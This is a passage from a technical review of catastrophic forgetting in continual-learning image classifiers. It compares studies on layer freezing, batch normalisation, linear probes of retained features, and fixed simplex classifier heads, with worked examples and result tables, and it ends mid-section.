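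Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from those of Ramasesh and colleagues. Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy only on the second task, they used only two tasks, and the layers they left unfrozen included the last layer and many batch-normalisation parameters, which Zhao and colleagues had found most sensitive. Batch normalisation can't explain the whole difference, because Ramasesh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their VGG networks, which didn't use it.

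To check the others, Zhao and colleagues froze one part of a ResNet-18 at a time after the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, and trained the rest with replay. These are the accuracies over all classes seen so far, in per cent:

| Frozen part | After task 2 | After task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 57.0 |
| First convolution | 79.6 | 55.6 |
| Block 1 (lowest) | 78.9 | 52.8 |
| Block 2 | 78.9 | 56.6 |
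| Block 3 | 80.4 | 56.5 |
| Block 4 (highest) | 80.7 | 54.0 |

After two tasks, freezing made little difference, in line with the earlier result. After five tasks, freezing block 1 lowered performance by about four points. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was around one to three points.

Even if freezing block 1 really lowered accuracy by four points, that doesn't show that changes in the block cause forgetting. If they did, and nothing else mattered, freezing it should have raised accuracy. More likely, later tasks needed features that block 1 hadn't learned from the first two classes. Accuracy over all classes combines how well the network learns new tasks with how well it keeps old ones, so the table doesn't show the two separately.

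### Batch normalisation

The finding about batch normalisation points to a source of forgetting that is neither the head nor an ordinary weight. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer so that its values have a stable average and spread:

y = γ (a − μ)/σ + β

Here a is the incoming value, and γ and β are trained like other weights. During training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of examples. At test time, the network uses running averages collected during training, which mostly describe the new data after a new task.

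Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the old images, but mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on the new ones. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the old statistics normalize a value of 3 from an old image to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. The new statistics normalize it to (3 − 5)/2 = −1, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network then loses that feature for the image even if no trained weight has changed.

Zhao and colleagues improved every replay method they tested by retraining a small set of sensitive parameters, mainly in the last layer and batch normalisation, on stored examples. This is better evidence that those parameters contribute to forgetting than how much they change alone. But it doesn't single out the head, because batch normalisation is part of the body.

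### Retraining parts of an object detector

*Forgetting Analysis by Module Probing for Online Object Detection with Faster R-CNN* (Wagner, Pellerin and Huet, 2024) makes the most direct case that the head is responsible for forgetting. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. A backbone extracts features from the image, a second module proposes regions that may contain an object, and two fully connected layers process each region. A box classifier, which is the head in the sense used here, then names the object, and a separate box regressor adjusts the edges of the box.

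The detector learned a stream of images in five stages, with no object from one stage returning as a target in a later one. Wagner and colleagues then froze some modules, retrained the others on data from the first stage, and checked whether performance recovered:

| Modules frozen | Does performance on stage 1 recover? |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Yes |
| Backbone and region proposals | Yes |
| Backbone, region proposals and fully connected layers | Yes |
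| Everything except the box regressor | No |
| Everything except the box classifier | Yes |

The last row is the most informative. Retraining the classifier alone was enough for the network to recognise the old objects again, so the layers below it still held the information needed. The row above it is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the box regressor could train there, and it doesn't affect the names that the classifier assigns. Wagner and colleagues didn't test a frozen classifier with a trainable backbone, which would have shown whether the backbone could adapt to the damaged classifier.

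A new classifier can also compensate for features that have changed without losing information. Recovery therefore shows that repairing the head is enough to restore performance, but not that only the head changed. Pretraining on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, may have made the backbone's features unusually durable.

Wagner and colleagues then changed the training itself. They left classes absent from the current batch out of the softmax, which removes the downward pushes on those classes' rows. Average precision at the end of the stream, a standard detection score, rose from 27.3 to 56.0 without replay. The gain was much smaller on a stream where old objects came back often (29.1 to 31.1), as one would expect if the missing upward pushes were the problem.

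This is strong evidence that competition between classes caused much of the forgetting. But the loss also determines the error signal that reaches the body, so better-preserved class rows may not account for all of the gain. Replay with the ordinary softmax reached 89.8 on the first stream, so the new loss left much of the problem unsolved.

### When layers depend on each other

Tests that restore or retrain one part of a network share a weakness because layers work only in combination. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer has the output v · u · x. It learns the old task with u = 1 and v = 1. New training then changes the weights to u = 2 and v = 0.25, and the output falls to half its correct value. Resetting only u reduces the output to a quarter of the correct value, and resetting only v raises it to double. Resetting either weight alone therefore increases the error,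 but resetting both removes it.

The forgetting in this example can't meaningfully be divided into percentages caused by each layer. *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* (2026) nevertheless assigns groups of layers shares that add up to 1, and relates these shares to an experiment that replaces individual layers. Such shares are reliable only if the layers interact weakly.

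In practice, layers may interact strongly. The formula of Moser and colleagues leaves out these interactions because it adds up a separate term for each layer. But when they measured the interactions in ResNet-50, the coupling between neighbouring stages was about as strong as the curvature within the stages.

This limits what the resets by Ramasesh and colleagues can prove. When old upper layers work again on top of new lower layers, the lower layers can't have changed in a way that matters much to task 1. But the upper layers may still have contained information about task 1 before the reset, because resetting them would restore performance even if their activations had only stopped matching the old head.

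Ramasesh and colleagues came closer to testing for information in a variant where they kept the lower stages as they were after task 2, reset the upper stages, and retrained the upper stages on task 1. Retraining only the last couple of stages almost restored the original accuracy, and some networks exceeded it. The lower stages therefore still held the information needed for task 1, and may have improved during task 2. Testing the upper stages requires training a new classifier on their activations without resetting anything. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), such classifiers recovered less of the old task from each successive block, which suggests that the upper layers had lost some information as well.

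## How much of a forgotten task survives in the features?

A network can fail completely on an old task while its features still separate the old classes. Wagner and colleagues' object detector, for example, recovered when only its classifier was retrained. Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from an early view that features forget little to a newer one that they do forget, in a way that is harder to detect. Both sides mostly use linear probes but disagree about what to compare the probes' accuracy with.

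### How a linear probe works

To use a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the body, records its features for the old task's training images, trains a new linear head on them, and measures that head's accuracy on the old task's test images. To measure forgetting, the experimenter does this twice, once with the body φ_a from just after the old task and once with the later body φ_b. Each body gets the head that suits it best:

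W_a* = argmin_W L(W φ_a(X), Y) and W_b* = argmin_W L(W φ_b(X), Y)

Here X and Y are the old images and labels, and L is the training loss. The deep forgetting defined earlier is the accuracy of W_a* on φ_a minus that of W_b* on φ_b.

The probe is trained on labelled data from the old task, which the network no longer has access to, so some of the probe's accuracy comes from what it learns from those labels. Even a body with random weights preserves some information about an image, so a probe on an untrained network usually does better than chance. A probe accuracy of 60% on a forgotten task therefore means little without the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network for comparison.

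### Rearranged features and lost features

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) argues for probes with a thought experiment. If training only permutes the features, an unchanged head fails completely even though the features still contain the same information.

Accuracy on an old task can fall to zero even when the features still separate its classes. Suppose cats have the features (3, 1) and dogs (1, 3), and the head has the row (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog. A cat then scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog, and the head classifies both animals correctly. If later training swaps the two features, cats have (1, 3) and dogs (3, 1). The same head now labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero. A linear probe trained on the new features would learn the row (0, 1) for cat and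 (1, 0) for dog and return accuracy to 100%.

The same holds for any change that a matrix can undo. If the new features are Aφ(x) and A has an inverse, the head WA⁻¹ gives exactly the old scores. But if later training gave cats and dogs the same features, say (2, 2), no head could tell them apart.

Masip and colleagues draw this distinction for individual patterns, such as "furry" or "curved", each of which a layer encodes along some direction v_i. A pattern can become misaligned with the weights that read it, which new weights can repair. It can also lose capacity, which they define as

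C_i = (v_i · v_i)² / Σ_j (v_i · v_j)²

where the sum runs over all the patterns in the layer. With v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), both have a capacity of 1. If v_2 turns to (0.8, 0.6), the capacity of the first pattern falls to 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61.

With two patterns in two dimensions, a later layer can still read out the first pattern and cancel the second by using the weights (1, −1.33), though these also amplify any noise. Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers cannot recover lost capacity is therefore too strong for this case, but it does hold for at least some patterns when a layer encodes more of them than it has dimensions. Wasilewski and colleagues simulated such a layer, using artificial data with known underlying patterns. The patterns that faded fastest were weakly encoded and overlapped heavily with others, while strongly encoded patterns tended to last despite the overlap.

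### The case that features forget little

Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then on indoor scenes, bird species and flowers, with a separate head for each task. ImageNet accuracy at the network's own output fell steeply, but probe accuracy fell much less. They give exact figures for a larger network, VGG-16, which reached 71.6% on ImageNet before learning one other task. The table compares ordinary training with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that trains the network to keep its earlier outputs on the new images.

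| Second task | Training | ImageNet accuracy at the output | ImageNet accuracy with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Ordinary | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| Scenes | LwF | 65.3% | 68.0% |
| Birds | Ordinary | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Birds | LwF | 63.6% | 67.2% |

After ordinary training on the birds, accuracy on the old task had fallen by 20.7 points at the output, but the probe came within 7.1 points of the original accuracy. LwF was nearly 13 points more accurate than ordinary training at the output, but less than three points more accurate with a probe. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from keeping the body and the old head matched.

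The gap was larger on Split CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the first of ten tasks fell from 82.2% to 20.8% (guessing gives 10%), but a probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5% but hardly changed the final output accuracy (21.2%), so measuring only the output would have missed the benefit of width.

Davari and colleagues also repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues, with probes on every block of a ResNet. Output accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Probe accuracy in the top block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, even though that block's activations had changed a great deal (its CKA had dropped to 0.22). In the lower blocks, probe accuracy changed by little more than a point and sometimes rose.

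They concluded that features under ordinary training often "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". They tested only the task-incremental setting and left class-incremental learning for later work.

Some of their own results suggest that a probe measures more than memory. When they trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task fell and later rose, although the network saw no more images from that task. In an online version, where the network passes through the data only once, its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after learning it and 12.2% at the end. A probe at the end scored 39.8%, more than twice the network's best accuracy. Part of this gap arises because the probe had 20 passes through the data. But later tasks probably improved the features too, and that improvement isn't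 something the network retained from the first task.

### A complete collapse at the output

Ayushman Trivedi and Bhavika Melwani make a stronger claim in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without any method to reduce forgetting, and accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to exactly zero. Random guessing among that task's ten classes would be about 10% accurate, so the zero suggests that a single head scored old and new classes together and the newer ones always scored higher.

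Probe accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. Trivedi and Melwani also froze the final body and retrained the head on the first task, which brought accuracy back to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original. They conclude that the network still has most of the knowledge and has lost access to it. These are their probe results for the first task, by block:

| Block | Right after task 1 | After task 10 |
|---|---|---|
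| 1 (lowest) | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 4 (highest) | 61.6% | 46.8% |

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The probe and the retrained head are both linear heads trained on the same task with the same frozen body, although Trivedi and Melwani present the retrained head as a stronger test. The five-point difference between them presumably comes from how each was trained. Their third piece of evidence is that saved copies of the network still perform as they did when saved, but saved weights don't change, so this doesn't show what survives later training.

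The first task's original accuracy is also uncertain. Another table in the paper lists it as 63.0% instead of 54.8%, without explanation. Measured against 63.0%, the retrained head recovers 66% of the original accuracy.

A more serious problem is that they report no probe of an untrained network, or of one trained only on the other nine tasks. Without either, we can't tell how much of the 46.8% depends on having learned the first task. A probe of the lowest block reaches 66.7% after all ten tasks, which is more than the network itself ever scored on task 1 by either figure. The lowest block also did better than the top block right after task 1. Much of this accuracy therefore seems to require only simple image features, which a network could learn from almost any photographs.

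Trivedi and Melwani also measured how much of the final features lies along the main directions of the old ones. The top five directions held 5.4%, and the top 300 held 58.3%. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so 300 directions picked at random would hold about 59% on average. Trivedi and Melwani infer that the old information survives, spread thinly over many dimensions. The same numbers would appear if later tasks had replaced most of the old features with new ones that happen to separate the old classes.

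### Forgetting as a share of what was learned

Hess and colleagues dealt with the problem of the starting point by asking how much of a task's own contribution disappears. Their relative forgetting, introduced earlier, divides the accuracy lost since learning a task by the accuracy gained in learning it, and it works for output and probe accuracies alike. The following figures are invented, for a task with five classes:

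| | Before the task | Right after it | After later tasks | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20% | 85% | 25% | 60 points | 60/65 = 92% |
| Probe | 70% | 86% | 71% | 15 points | 15/16 = 94% |

Probe accuracy drops a quarter as many points as output accuracy, but slightly more relative to the gain from training on the task. The output starts at chance because the task's head is untrained, while the probe starts at 70% because earlier tasks have already given the body useful features. Training on the task added only 16 points to the probe's accuracy, and 15 of them were later lost.

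Relative forgetting becomes unreliable when training on a task adds little to the probe's accuracy. If accuracy had gone from 84% to 86% and then to 83%, the relative loss would be 150%, and a one-point error in any of the three measurements would change it greatly.

Hess and colleagues used Split MiniImageNet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 19 of the tasks, kept the last for testing, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. For most tasks, the features lost nearly all of the accuracy gained by training on the task, about the same proportion as the output lost. They found similar trends on CIFAR-100 and when they replaced the linear probe with a classifier based on the labels of the 20 nearest training examples.

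The first few tasks were an exception, especially task 1. Relative forgetting of task 1 levelled off in the features after one or two more tasks, but kept rising towards 100% at the output. This matters for the earlier results because Davari and colleagues concentrated on the first task, and Trivedi and Melwani's probe results cover only that task.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, reproduced the main finding on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks and probed its features for task 5 throughout. Probe accuracy jumped when the network learned task 5, then quickly fell back to its earlier level.

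Kozal and colleagues also tested the probe on images that networks seem to memorise, meaning images they tend to classify correctly only when those images were in their training data. They estimated this by training 250 networks on random halves of the dataset. The probe's accuracy on these images followed the same rise and fall. But probes on features from other tasks also classified many of them correctly, so Kozal and colleagues warn that images memorised in ordinary training may not be the ones memorised in a task sequence. Another, simpler reason may be that the probe memorised some of the images itself, since they came from the training set and it was trained on task 5's training data.

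### A network that skipped the task

Why does the first task seem to last? Hess and colleagues suspected that it teaches features, such as edges and textures, that every later task teaches again. To check, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network can't remember the missing task, but it can learn anything that the other tasks have in common with it. The comparison is

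EXC(i,j) = probe accuracy of the full network on task j − probe accuracy of the network that skipped task j

with both measured after task i. A value above zero means that the full network has something the other tasks didn't supply.

| Task left out | Difference right after the task | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 points | 0.1 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
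| 5 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 1.2 |

Having trained on a task gave an advantage of about 15 points at first and about one point by the end. For task 1, whose features had seemed the most durable, the final advantage was 0.1 points. Almost all of the apparent memory of task 1 was information that could also be learned from other tasks.

All nine final differences are above zero, so a small trace of the forgotten task may remain. Hess and colleagues consider the measurement errors, mostly around one point, too large to be sure of this. The full network also had one more task's worth of training, which could explain a difference of this size.

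The test can detect memory where there is some. With LwF, the difference for task 6 stayed above zero, so that network kept something specific to the task. LwF's lead in Davari and colleagues' probe results was only a few points out of a total accuracy of 67%, but those points may be most of what the network kept from the old task in particular.

### A network that keeps every copy

Forgetting features could be harmless for future learning if the network loses only features useful for a single task. Hess and colleagues tested this on the held-out task. They saved a copy of the body after each of the 19 tasks, joined the features from all the copies into one vector, and trained a probe on it. This ensemble learns one task at a time, exactly as the ordinary network does, but it can't forget because the saved copies never change.

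Compared with an untrained network, the ordinary network raised probe accuracy on the held-out task by 24.9 points and the ensemble raised it by 36.5. Most of the ordinary network's gain came from the first task. After that it improved by 9.3%, against 27.4% for the ensemble. (If those percentages are relative to the accuracy after task 1, the figures together imply that a probe on the untrained network scored about 45%, where guessing gives 20%. This is the kind of baseline that Trivedi and Melwani's results lack.)

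The ensemble's longer feature vector might make classes easier to separate for reasons unrelated to memory. Hess and colleagues therefore compressed it to the ordinary length, keeping the directions with the most variance. The compressed vector did slightly worse than the full one but still clearly better than the ordinary network. So the forgotten features would have been useful for new tasks too.

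Keeping features fixed isn't enough to make them useful, though. PackNet, a method that reserves separate weights for each task, forgot nothing in the same experiments but gained only 19.5 points on the held-out task, less than ordinary training did. Hess and colleagues think its features were too specific to each task to help with others.

Comparing the sequential network with one trained on all the data at once would overstate forgetting, as Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. They divided image datasets at random into four parts, so that the distribution never changed, and trained on one part after another. An ensemble of saved copies had forgotten nothing, but it still did worse than a network that trained at each stage on all the data so far. Forgetting cannot explain the remaining gap, which they attribute to never seeing the parts together.

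In a small example with handwritten digits, the first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. Joint training did better at this than the ensemble, apparently because a network trained on both tasks together learns features for odd and even that also tolerate noise. Saved copies can't combine the two skills, since neither copy was trained on a task that required such features.

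### Mapping new features back to old ones

Probes judge features by whether they separate classes. A more direct question is whether a linear map can turn the new features back into the old ones. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, built a theory on this question. Their measure, at any chosen layer, is

D = min_T max_x ‖φ_old(x) − T φ_new(x)‖

D is the largest error left on any old training input x after the best linear map T from the new features to the old ones. If D is zero, T recovers the old features exactly, so for any head C that worked on them, CT works equally well on the new ones, and a probe would lose no accuracy. In the experiments, D rose and fell closely with the loss in probe accuracy.

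Kim and colleagues prove that, if a linear map can align a layer's weights from before and after the later training,

D ≤ μcR (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest old feature vector, and μ and c are constants of the network that are never below 1. ω is the largest change in the layer below, divided by the longest vector there. If ω grows steadily with the number of later tasks, as they assume, the bound first rises and then levels off. The fraction is 0.11 when ω is 0.1 and 1 when ω is 1. It peaks at about 1.21 when ω is 2.41, then sinks back towards 1. (The paper gives the peak as 1.35, which doesn't match its own formula.)

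The bound is informative only while the features have changed little. Setting T to zero, which discards the new features entirely, gives an error of at most R. The bound levels off at μcR, which is no lower than R, so at that level it doesn't rule out that the network has lost everything.

The theory also limits how quickly the bound can level off. This limit is higher for upper layers and lower for wide networks, which suggests that forgetting is faster near the output and slower when layers are wide. Experiments with 50 small tasks from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet were consistent with this. The loss in probe accuracy on task 1 grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a range. On CIFAR-100, the loss stopped growing sooner in upper layers and later in wider networks.

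Kim and colleagues found that, in every layer, the features from just after task 1 were much closer to the final network's features than to an untrained network's. They infer that the network retained substantial information about task 1. But the features of a network trained only on the other 49 tasks might be just as close, since it would have learned many of the same general features. They compared the final network only with an untrained one and tracked only the first task, so the result doesn't contradict Hess and colleagues.

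Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, asked a similar question about individual patterns. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18's features just after it had learned a task, to break those features into a longer list of recurring patterns. They checked which patterns were still active for the same images after further training. Many seemed to have vanished, but a large share of these came back once a linear map had aligned the new features with the old. Recovery became somewhat harder as more tasks followed.

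The map learns from the old task's images, as a probe does, so it can rebuild a pattern out of features that the network learned later. Filus and colleagues also counted as "decodable" some patterns that did not come back, but this standard is lenient because a pattern qualifies if a classifier correctly detects it in even one test image. Their results support the view that much of what disappears is still readable, but do not show whether the network kept it or learned it again.

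### What each comparison can establish

The studies disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest, because they answer different questions.

| Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Probe and the network's own output, both now | Whether a new head would restore accuracy |
| Probe now and probe right after learning | Whether the old classes have become harder to separate |
| The same loss, divided by what the task added | How much of the task's own contribution has gone |
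| Probe now and probe on a network that skipped the task | Whether the network keeps anything that only this task taught |
| Final features and features from all saved copies | How much useful information later training removed |

Davari and colleagues' results strongly support the claim in the first row. For the second row, they show a real loss, usually much smaller than the loss at the output. Trivedi and Melwani's results support the same conclusions for a single-head network, but less securely. The stronger conclusion that a network still has the knowledge it gained from a task depends on the claims in the later rows, which neither study tests. Where Hess and colleagues tested those claims, ordinary training preserved very little of that knowledge.

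The invented example shows how both positions can be right. The old task can still be decoded from the features with 71% accuracy, compared with 25% at the output, so anyone with labelled data from that task could recover most of the accuracy by training a new head. But if a network that never saw the task also reaches 70% with a new head, the earlier training on the task now adds only one percentage point.

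## Does freezing the head reduce forgetting?

A new head can often restore much of the accuracy on a forgotten task, so an obvious precaution is never to let the old head change. This removes only one cause of forgetting. If W and b stay fixed, the scores of an old input x still change by

f′(x) − f(x) = W (φ′(x) − φ(x))

whenever training changes the body. A fixed head can't stop feature drift, so something else has to hold the features in place. Most methods with fixed heads therefore add replay or distillation, which trains the network to keep the outputs or features it had before the new task. Their overall results show little about the head until these additions are separated out.

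Researchers have tried freezing the whole head and, as a weaker measure, freezing only the rows of old classes. They have also tried the opposite, freezing the body while the head trains.

### A head that never trains

In class-incremental learning, the head usually gains rows as classes arrive, and training moves the old rows to make room for the new ones. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers*, replaced this expanding head with a frozen one that has a row for every current and future class from the start. All the rows take part in the softmax from the first task, so the body learns early to keep its features away from the directions reserved for later classes.

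Nobody knows in advance which future classes will resemble each other, so Pernici and colleagues placed all the rows at equal distances. The rows point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. For K classes, each row has length 1 and any two rows satisfy

w_i · w_j = −1/(K − 1)

This is the lowest value that all pairs can share. If the body produces at least K features, one way to build the rows is

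E = √(K/(K − 1)) U (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ)

where U has K perpendicular columns of length 1, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. The bracket shifts the K directions so that they add up to zero, and the square root restores their length to 1. The columns of E are the class rows.

With three classes and two features, the rows could be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). They are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. An image with the features (1, 0) scores 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The angle shrinks towards 90 degrees as classes are added, and is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for 100.

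Ordinary networks tend towards the same arrangement by themselves. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training on balanced data continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training set. The features of all images in a class converge on the class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out into a simplex, and each class row lines up with its class average. The network then gives the same answers as a nearest-mean classifier. A task sequence disrupts neural collapse because the data are never balanced, and later work treats the fixed simplex as a way to impose the arrangement.

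Pernici and colleagues compared the fixed head with an ordinary expanding one. Both used the same replay, so the difference between them comes from the head. These are final accuracies over all classes, in per cent:

| Dataset | Stored examples | Expanding head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Permuted MNIST | 100 | 64.2 | 81.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | 1,100 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
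| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,100 | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1,400 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 5,600 | 51.8 | 51.8 |

The fixed head made almost no difference on photographs. The only large gain was on Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the digits' pixels in its own way, and most of that gain disappeared when more examples were stored.

They also trained a network with only two features so that they could plot the features and the head's rows. Each new class shifted the old classes when the head was trained, but not when it was fixed. Both networks were equally accurate, though. Rearranging the classes does no harm as long as the head and the features move together, just as permuting the features does no harm if the head is permuted to match.

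### Where the fixed head clearly helps

The results are better in few-shot class-incremental learning, where a network first learns many classes from plenty of data and then adds new ones from a handful of images each. *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplex head to this setting. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, the network learned 60 classes from their full training data, then eight groups of five classes with five images per class. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, it learned 100 species, then ten groups of ten.

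After the first stage they froze the body and trained only a small projection layer between the body and the head. They also stored the average feature vector of each old class and replayed it to the projection layer. Keeping all of this the same, they swapped the trained head for a fixed simplex:

| Dataset | Final accuracy, trained head | Final accuracy, fixed head | Drop since first stage, trained head | Drop since first stage, fixed head |
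|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 50.0% | 56.7% | 34.5 points | 28.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 54.4% | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| CUB-200 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 29.2 | 23.3 |

Adding the drop to the final accuracy gives the accuracy after the first stage, which differs by at most 0.6 points between the two heads. So the fixed head didn't start from a better network, and its gain came from a smaller drop later. This is good evidence for the fixed head, but the conditions were favourable because the body could not drift at all and the stored averages limited drift in the projection layer.

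Yang and colleagues gained a little more by replacing cross-entropy with a loss that only pulls the features towards their own class row:

L = ½ (w_y · z/‖z‖ − 1)²

The loss is zero when the features point exactly along w_y, the head's row for the correct class. Cross-entropy also pushes features away from the other rows, which Yang and colleagues consider unnecessary when the rows are already as far apart as possible. Final accuracy rose to between 56% and 59% on the three datasets.

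### When the body trains too

A fixed head can make drift worse when the body is still being trained. Suppose a network with the three-class rows above has learned A and B and is now trained on C, whose images produce features close to A's. A trained head could move row C part of the way towards those features, but with a fixed head the body has to move the features all the way to (−0.5, −0.87). If the A images share the same internal patterns, their features may move too, say from (1, 0) to (−0.2, −0.8). They would then score −0.2 for A and 0.79 for C, so the network would label them C even though no row has changed.

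Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse Terminus*, give this as the reason why their few-shot method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary class-incremental learning. New classes start far from their assigned rows, dominate the loss and pull the body away from the old classes. Their solution is a moving target. At the start of each stage, a new class's row is the average of its current features, and over the E epochs of the stage it slides to its place in the simplex:

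w = (e/E) w_simplex + (1 − e/E) w_average

where e is the current epoch. They also used distillation and replayed 20 images per class. The table compares heads on 100 ImageNet classes, of which the network learned 50 first and the rest in 5, 10 or 25 steps. The figures are accuracies averaged over all stages.

| Head | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (LUCIR, an earlier method) | 70.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
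| New rows kept at their starting averages | 62.7% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| Fixed simplex | 78.2% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Moving target ending in the simplex | 79.3% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

The first row differs from the paper's own comparison of heads, which lists LUCIR at 66.3%, 60.8% and 53.0%. According to the paper's main table, those are LUCIR's results on CIFAR-100, so the comparison mixes two datasets. With the right figures, the fixed simplex is ahead of the trained head by 8 to 11 points instead of 12 to 21.

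LUCIR also uses distillation and replay, so those can't explain the gap, but its loss functions are different. When Yang and colleagues combined LUCIR's losses with the moving target, their lead was 5.7 to 9.3 points. That is probably the best estimate of what the head contributes here, though the LUCIR figures seem to come from earlier work rather than a matching run.

A head with its rows frozen at the starting averages did worse than a trained head (second row of the table), so freezing the rows isn't enough. Their spacing matters at least as much. The exact angle matters less, since rows at right angles scored only one to two points below the simplex.

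Both papers by Yang and colleagues include a proof that training with a fixed simplex reaches neural collapse whatever the order or balance of the classes. The proof removes the body and treats each example's features as free variables. In this model, training on a new class can't move an old example's features because the two share no parameters. The theorem therefore rules out feature drift by assumption, but feature drift is the problem that a fixed head leaves unsolved.

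### Separating the head from distillation and replay

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, object to fixing the whole simplex in advance because this requires knowing the number of classes, and the rows may point in directions that don't suit the features. Their method trains normally on the first task, finds the simplex closest to the resulting class averages, and adds corners before each new task. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) also adds corners as classes arrive.

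The head in this method is only nearly fixed, because old corners must shift a little to stay equally spaced as new classes are added. The formula for E implies that a row from a ten-class first task turns by about 13 degrees when ten more classes are added, and by about 17.5 degrees in total once there are 100 classes.

The loss combines cross-entropy, the pull towards each class's corner, and distillation of the features, and the network also replays stored images. At test time, it picks the class whose corner is closest in angle to the features. Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time on Split CIFAR-100, with 500 stored images:

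| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.9% |
| Without the pull towards the corners | 23.2% |
| Without distillation | 20.0% |
| First simplex random, then expanded | 45.0% |
| Whole simplex fixed in advance | 33.5% |
| Ordinary trained head used to classify | 44.5% |
| Replay with an ordinary head, for comparison | 22.4% |

Without distillation, the method did slightly worse than plain replay, even though it still used the simplex. This is the clearest sign that an equiangular head doesn't prevent forgetting by itself when the body trains. Distillation without the pull towards the corners did little better than plain replay, but that version may be unfairly weak, because features are hard to classify by their nearest corner if nothing pulls them towards the corners.

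Accuracy fell by only 4.4 points when an ordinary trained head classified the images, so most of the improvement over plain replay must be in the features. The corners help mainly as fixed targets for the body, and less as a better set of class rows.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of those targets separately. They added only the pull towards the corners to two methods that already used distillation and replay, and kept the original heads. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 38.9% for iCaRL, and from 37.7% to 40.8% for LUCIR. These gains of three to six points are far smaller than the rise from 22.4% to 48.9% when they added both the target and distillation to plain replay.

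Wang and colleagues say the simplex fixed in advance did so badly because a large simplex crowds the classes together. This can't be the whole explanation, since going from 10 classes to 100 narrows the angle between them by only six degrees. Yang and colleagues, in *Neural Collapse Terminus*, used a simplex with 1,000 corners for 100 classes and lost at most one point. The two methods differ in other ways, including the moving target, which may matter more than the number of corners.

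Even the full method forgets a lot. Without stored images, it reached 32.3% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, with average forgetting of 45.9 points. When the network was given the task identity at test time, accuracy was 84.6% and forgetting was 4.4 points. Storing 500 images reduced forgetting to 24.3 points without the task identity, but forgetting with it stayed at about 4.4 points.

### Why equal rows don't prevent unequal scores

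Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, looked for the source of this gap by retraining Wang and colleagues' method and splitting its accuracy in two:

P(correct) = P(right task) × P(right class, given the right task)

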